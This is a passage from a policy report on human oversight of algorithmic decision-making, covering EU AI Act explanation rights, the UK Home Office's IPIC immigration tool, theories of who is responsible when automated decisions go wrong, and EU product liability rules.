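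| AI Act, Article 14 | Operators | A system they can interpret, override and stop | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Operators and affected people | Training and authority for operators; notice for affected people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

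It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply, because the article is not in the chapter on high-risk systems. Read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Someone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 should therefore rely on the GDPR as well.

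White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the European Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Act changes, and that these were still under negotiation. One would make it easier to refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. That could affect someone who asks for their file to challenge a decision.

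### IPIC and the unequal duty to give reasons

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the AI Act does not apply there, and British courts may consider the two credit rulings but need not follow them. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select people for immigration enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International pieced together how it works from documents released under freedom of information law. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes "business rules" that search records of people's nationality, health, convictions, associates and past detention. The tool then recommends actions, such as preparing to remove someone from the country, and an official accepts each recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold.

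An official who rejects a recommendation must choose a reason from a menu, but one who accepts it doesn't have to give a reason. Under the rules on preparing removals, officials have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance. Privacy International calls these differences "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept.

The Home Office collects reasons from officials only when they reject a recommendation. Its training materials say these reasons help to identify problems with the rules or the data, which is a sensible purpose. But suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and officials reject 40 of those and accept the other 60. The Home Office gets 40 reasons that could help it improve the tool, and none for the 60 mistakes that could lead to someone's detention or removal.

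Even the reasons it does collect may not be very informative. The Home Office's own evaluation found that officials chose "not listed" disproportionately often. It also found that they accepted more recommendations than under earlier systems, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that officials were checking them less.

An acceptance rate doesn't show how much the officials' review adds, for the same reason that agreement with a classifier is a poor measure of a moderator. A better test would be to mix 20 invented cases with known mistakes into the queue. If officials accepted 15 of them, their review would be adding little, and Privacy International could argue strongly that the decisions were in effect automated.

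### The Home Office's reply and the regulator's response

The Home Office had already set out its position during an earlier dispute over the documents. *Decision notice* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, records the Home Office's statements that IPIC only makes recommendations, has not been trained on data and does not profile people. The Home Office also said that it sets no targets for accepting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. An accepted action doesn't happen until someone enters it in another system.

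That extra step gives officials another chance to notice a mistake only if they check the case again instead of copying the recommendation. Under the GDPR, profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, so handwritten rules can count as profiling. The absence of training data therefore matters less than the Home Office's reply might suggest. Privacy International says the Home Office's own data protection assessment acknowledged profiling.

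The distinction matters more under the AI Act, which doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. An EU country could use a tool like IPIC and argue that Article 86 doesn't apply. Yet fixed rules should be easier to explain than a trained model, because the organisation can list exactly which ones a person met. The obstacle to explaining IPIC's results is secrecy rather than complexity.

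The Home Office argues that people could use details of the rules to make their cases a low priority and avoid enforcement. Privacy International replies that people would also need to know how the tool weighs each fact and be able to change those facts. In November 2024 the ICO accepted the Home Office's argument and let it keep parts of the documents secret. The argument is stronger against publishing all the rules than against telling one man that the tool shows no pending appeal in his case.

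The ICO also accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but in a freedom of information case that did not decide whether the tool complied with data protection law. Privacy International raised that question in a complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in IPIC and in a related tool for reviewing GPS tags, or at least to make their use lawful. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that month that the ICO was investigating.

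The ICO had apparently not published a decision by early December 2026, more than 15 months after the complaint. This is not unusually slow, since Privacy International's August 2022 complaint about GPS tagging took about a year and a half to lead to an enforcement notice. But Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action.

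The law changed while the complaint was pending. According to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They included a replacement for Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules are not retroactive, so the regulator may have to judge IPIC's earlier use under the old ones.

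Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". People subject to significant decisions of this kind are entitled to information about them and can make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. But ministers can define by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The government that runs IPIC therefore has some power to decide whether its own officials' checks count. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming in November.

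### Which rights could stop a wrong decision

Suppose Home Office records wrongly show that a man has no pending appeal. IPIC recommends preparing his removal, and an official accepts the recommendation on Monday. After five days, the official can no longer change that acceptance in the tool. Even if the man somehow learned about it and made an Article 15 request that Monday, he might wait a month for a reply. The Home Office may also withhold data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control.

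He would be unlikely to ask about IPIC. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says that people subject to IPIC were not told how the tool was used in their cases. A duty to notify them, like the one in Article 26 of the AI Act, would at least let them know that there was a tool to ask about.

Article 15 is more useful afterwards. The law firm Duncan Lewis found references to IPIC in files its clients had obtained through access requests. The man's lawyer could use his file to correct the record or challenge the removal. But IPIC reportedly keeps its recommendations for at least five years while deleting the other personal data it used. An investigator might learn that the tool had selected the man but be unable to reconstruct why, and would find no record of why the official accepted the recommendation.

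Giving the man this information before the Home Office acted would be more likely to prevent the mistake. Officials preparing a removal already serve the person with a notice of liability to removal. They could add the main facts IPIC used, including that no appeal was pending, and allow a few days for corrections. Advance notice would make less sense before a planned detention, because some people would disappear. The official could instead record which facts justified the detention and when someone last confirmed them.

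Requiring a reason for every acceptance would slow officials down. An official who accepts 50 recommendations a day would spend 50 minutes giving reasons if each took a minute. The Home Office could limit the requirement to decisions on detention, removal and the loss of benefits. The official should have to name the evidence, because a menu with one button marked "appropriate" would satisfy the requirement without improving anything.

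Officials also need a way to correct the data. On 25 November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border system separate from IPIC. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports that inaccurate records led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. Border staff could not correct the records and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. The Home Office had also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record to correct. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to a team that could no longer change the records. An explanation that exposed a wrong record would have been little use to these officers.

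Challenging a whole system can help people who don't know that it has affected them. Constantino describes the Dutch government's SyRI system, which scored people for their risk of welfare fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court found it unlawful, partly because the government would not reveal how it worked. Nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged them. Privacy International also challenged IPIC as a whole, but its complaint came almost seven years after the Home Office started using a live version in 2018.

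## Where responsibility should fall: operator, organisation, developer or no one

Even when a complete file on a wrong decision shows who did what, people may disagree about who should answer for the harm. Some would hold the operator responsible, others the organisation or the developer, and some philosophers think blaming anyone would be unfair in certain cases.

### When the operator had the final say

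The simplest argument for blaming the operator is that they could have said no. A detective can decline to ask for a warrant, and a nurse can examine the patient. Some operators would also check less carefully if they never had to answer for a mistake.

Crootof and colleagues accept this argument when the operator has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Scott O'Connell, the Florida detective who sought Robert Dillon's arrest, seems to have had all four, if the claims in Dillon's lawsuit are true. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender could reject names but knew almost nothing about the men.

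American judges do not always look for these conditions. Crootof and colleagues write that when robots are involved in accidents, judges regularly hold a human in the loop liable, rather than people further away who may have been better able to prevent the accident.

Blaming operators will make them more careful only if they feel responsible while they are working. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which drivers who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over. Drivers generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

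This suggests that telling operators they are responsible may not be enough to make them check. However, the study was about drivers' intentions, and a nurse or targeting officer may behave differently. The Lavender officer who called himself "a stamp of approval" described a similar detachment, but he was one person.

### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

Whether an operator failed also depends on what the job was. Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers often worry about a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They identify nine roles that the person might have:

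| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | A doctor notices that the recommended treatment needs a blood transfusion, which the patient refuses |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains why someone lost a benefit |
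| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | A judge hears a defendant before sentencing |
| Accountability | Ensure that someone is answerable | A doctor signs the final diagnosis |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | An agency announces that a person reviews every case |
| Friction | Slow the process down | An officer must write a reason before approving a target |
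| Warm body | Preserve a job | A union negotiates to keep drivers in automated trucks |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A clerk enters a customer's details and explains the result |

Their "warm body" is someone whose job the rules protect, whereas Htin uses the term for anyone without influence over the result.

Someone hired to explain decisions must understand them but doesn't need the power to change them. Correcting errors does require that power, so it would be unfair to blame the person hired to explain decisions for not correcting them.

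Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state the person's role, or to make those who design or use the system state it. They suggest fines or a presumption of bad faith for those who refuse. A company is unlikely to write that it employs someone to take the blame, but a false description could still be useful in court. If a hospital says its nurses correct the software's errors but gives them 30 seconds per alert, that description is evidence against the hospital.

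### When the organisation set the conditions

The organisation chooses the threshold and the staffing, can measure errors that no operator would notice, and often gains from the speed that makes checking difficult. These are good reasons to hold it responsible even when an operator made the last mistake.

Crootof and colleagues describe how, in 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. The indicator showing which station had control was too small for either helmsman to notice. The ship hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. No one responsible for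 developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a similar argument about Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The companies behind the face-search system also blamed the investigation. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own estimate, was nearly always wrong.

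One objection to holding the organisation responsible is that individuals can avoid blame. For example, a city may pay compensation with public money while the manager who chose the threshold keeps their job. An inquiry should therefore identify who made the important choices and what they knew. Another objection is that an organisation can't always discover a defect that its supplier has hidden.

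### Green's test before an agency uses an algorithm

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws. He found that they relied on people to catch errors, even though most research suggests people can't do so reliably. The policies also let governments promote an algorithm as better than human judgement while pointing to human judgement as the safeguard.

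Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it must not change any.

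He proposes that an agency write a report before using an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the report and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud shows why evidence about human oversight matters. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong. When a person also reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding. That was probably a large improvement, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. But at the same error rate, more than four in ten people accused after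 a human review would still be innocent. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have had to find out this error rate before it accused anyone.

His test is stricter than the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, which measured the accuracy of a sepsis model but not what nurses did with its alerts. A hospital could meet the stricter standard by comparing wards with and without the alerts. This would take longer, and a delay can harm patients if the software is good. Outside review is important because an agency eager to use a system might design an easy test for itself. A military could give the evidence on a secret targeting system to an independent inspector, since a public vote would be unrealistic.

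Green doesn't think better oversight can fix every system. He wants governments to ban police face recognition because he considers it unjust even when it is accurate.

### When only the developer could know

A developer chooses the training data and sees the test results, so it may be the only party able to find a defect. Boeing, for example, initially blamed the pilots for the two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigators then found a design flaw in the plane's automated flight-control system. Crootof and colleagues write that Boeing had knowingly misled the regulator about the system. The pilots' training materials therefore lacked adequate information about it. Boeing had also considered and rejected a light that would have warned pilots when the system failed to activate.

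Htin adds an economic argument, the principle of the cheapest cost avoider, under which the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should pay for it. Suppose a developer could find and fix a defect for $500,000, while 400 hospitals would each have to spend $20,000, or $8 million in total, to find it themselves. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to find and fix the defect, which is cheaper than leaving the search to the hospitals.

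By the same principle, responsibility sometimes falls on the organisation. The American military, for example, was better placed than Palantir to check what the building in Minab was for. A developer also can't control whether a customer lowers the threshold or dismisses most of the staff.

Lawyers disagree about whether a developer should pay only if it was careless. Strict liability would make it pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Htin fears that this would discourage innovation, particularly the free release of software that others can adapt. He prefers a negligence rule under which a court presumes the developer was careless if its system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this by proving it had followed a recognised standard for managing risks. It would also have to keep fixing defects discovered after the sale.

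Judging a developer by whether it followed a standard would help an injured person who can't see inside the model. But a developer might follow every step of the standard and still sell a system that works badly in a particular hospital, so a court should also ask what the developer's tests found and whether it told its customers.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold manufacturers and operators responsible because they control what a machine does. But a learning machine can behave in ways that neither could predict, so "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought society must either ban such machines or accept the gap.

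Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon chooses its own target and kills civilians, the programmer may have warned the army that this could happen, the commander could not have predicted the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow believes a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

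The argument fits the cases in this report less well, because a person approved each action. Even so, the operator may have been unable to detect a mistake in the output they approved, and the developer may not have foreseen it.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the particular error. For example, a commander who approved Lavender's list knowing its error rate chose to endanger some people who were not fighters. This reply is convincing when someone has measured the error rate or could easily have done so. It is weaker for a new kind of failure that no reasonable test would have found.

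Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give a victim's family someone to hold to account, and might make the senior person more cautious. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty of a crime, so the agreement is a better basis for resignation or compensation than for prison.

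Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. For example, we can demand an explanation from someone without first proving that they deserve punishment.

In the same year, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own part in what happened, and a public accountability gap when citizens can't get an explanation from officials. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who should prevent harm don't know they have that duty or don't feel bound by it. The inquiry into the Minab strike has not been published, which leaves a public accountability gap even if several officers deserve blame. The driver study concerns the active responsibility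 gap.

The term "responsibility gap" has another meaning in research on group decisions, where it refers to an outcome for which no individual is responsible (*Higher-Order Responsibility*, 2025). *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a counterfactual test of whether someone could have prevented the outcome. Suppose three officers vote on a target and two votes are enough to approve it. If all three wrongly approve it, none of them could have stopped the strike by changing only their own vote, so there is a gap. If each officer has a veto, any of them could have stopped it, so there is no gap.

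The Israeli military says three human decisions come before a strike, an arrangement that resembles the version with vetoes. But the test only measures whether each person had the power to prevent the strike. The commander might still have had no reason to doubt what the analyst had written.

### A mathematical model of human involvement

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the mathematics of computation to describe how much a person contributes to a decision. They start with an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source called an oracle a question, and continue with the answer. The person is the oracle in their model, which means only that the developer can't program the person's answer in advance, not that the answer is always right.

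They then look for "real queries", which are points where the person's answer can change the set of possible results. The power to stop the program does not count. Their example is a route planner for a driver:

1. In trivial monitoring, the planner shows one route, which the driver can take or ignore. There are no real queries, because the planner would calculate the same route whatever the driver thought of it. Mathematically, the program is a total function, with a definite output for every input.
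2. In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. There is one real query, and the answer is the final result. This is a many-one reduction, because the program reduces the whole problem to a single question.
3. In involved interaction, the driver says that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming with her. Each answer can affect the next question, and there is no fixed limit on their number. The planner might eventually suggest a train or a different day. This is a Turing reduction, which can use the oracle repeatedly.

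Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because the driver can influence more of the decision and spot mistakes earlier. Each question also reveals something about what the program is doing.

But they argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Suppose the driver ends up on a flooded road. If the planner had shown her only one route, her part would be clear because she only accepted it, but she might not know why the planner chose that road. If she had answered a dozen questions, a log would make the choice easier to understand, but it would be harder to tell whether her answers or the planner's calculations had led her there.

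The trade-off has been argued for but not mathematically proven, and it may be possible to reduce the problem. An investigator with the original software could change the driver's departure time and see whether the planner still chose the flooded road. This won't always work, because a different time might prompt questions that the driver never answered.

An operator's contribution can be easy to identify even when blaming the operator would be unfair. Chiodo and colleagues classify the 2018 Uber crash as a case of trivial monitoring. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver should have been watching the road, but the warning gave her almost no chance to react.

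The word "trivial" is also misleading for some of the most serious decisions. An officer who can only approve or reject a target is a trivial monitor in this model, yet rejecting the target could save a family. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that stopping a system can be crucial for safety, but counting real queries doesn't measure how much the power to stop it matters.

The model is better at identifying nominal involvement, such as the bank's in the SCHUFA case if it refused everyone below a certain score. Chiodo and colleagues think requiring the bank to answer several real queries could have prevented this, though tired staff could also answer those without much thought.

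When nobody can trace the cause of a harm, one proposal is that courts learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had worked for several employers and could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure. An employer responsible for 30% of the exposure then paid 30% of the damages. Parliament later let victims recover the full amount from one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.

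A court could similarly hold a developer liable for biased training data and a hospital liable for overworking its nurses. But those two failures have no common measure, such as years of exposure, so any percentage split would be rather arbitrary. Letting the victim recover full damages from either one would at least spare them a dispute over the split.

### European product liability from December 2026

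The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected "no foreseeable agreement" among EU countries, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

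EU countries must add the new Product Liability Directive to their national laws by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The original text said after 9 December, but the EU corrected it. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws, and 12 others had drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have trouble using the new rules against a private company until the national law is in place.

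The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy, a legal blog, explains. Suppose that a hospital buys a new program in 2027 that misses an obvious tumour, and the delay injures the patient. She must still prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, according to Chambers' *Defective by Design*. The directive gives her two kinds of help:

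- Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
- Under Article 10, the court presumes that the program was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

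These rules partly close the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the patient can receive compensation without proving that anyone was to blame. But a developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This could bring back the gap for unforeseeable errors. Countries have some freedom to remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence should not help a developer that failed to run an available test.

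The directive covers injuries to people but not purely financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract would have no claim under it. Someone wrongly arrested after a face search might have a claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but probably not for lost wages alone.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) is also less useful against the organisation. If the hospital chose a threshold that made a sound program miss the tumour, the program may not have been defective. The patient could still sue the hospital under national law, because the directive leaves other kinds of claims available. But she might have to prove the hospital's fault without the new presumptions, the kind of problem the withdrawn directive was meant to ease.

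Members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive that directive in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't give the injured patient a right to compensation.
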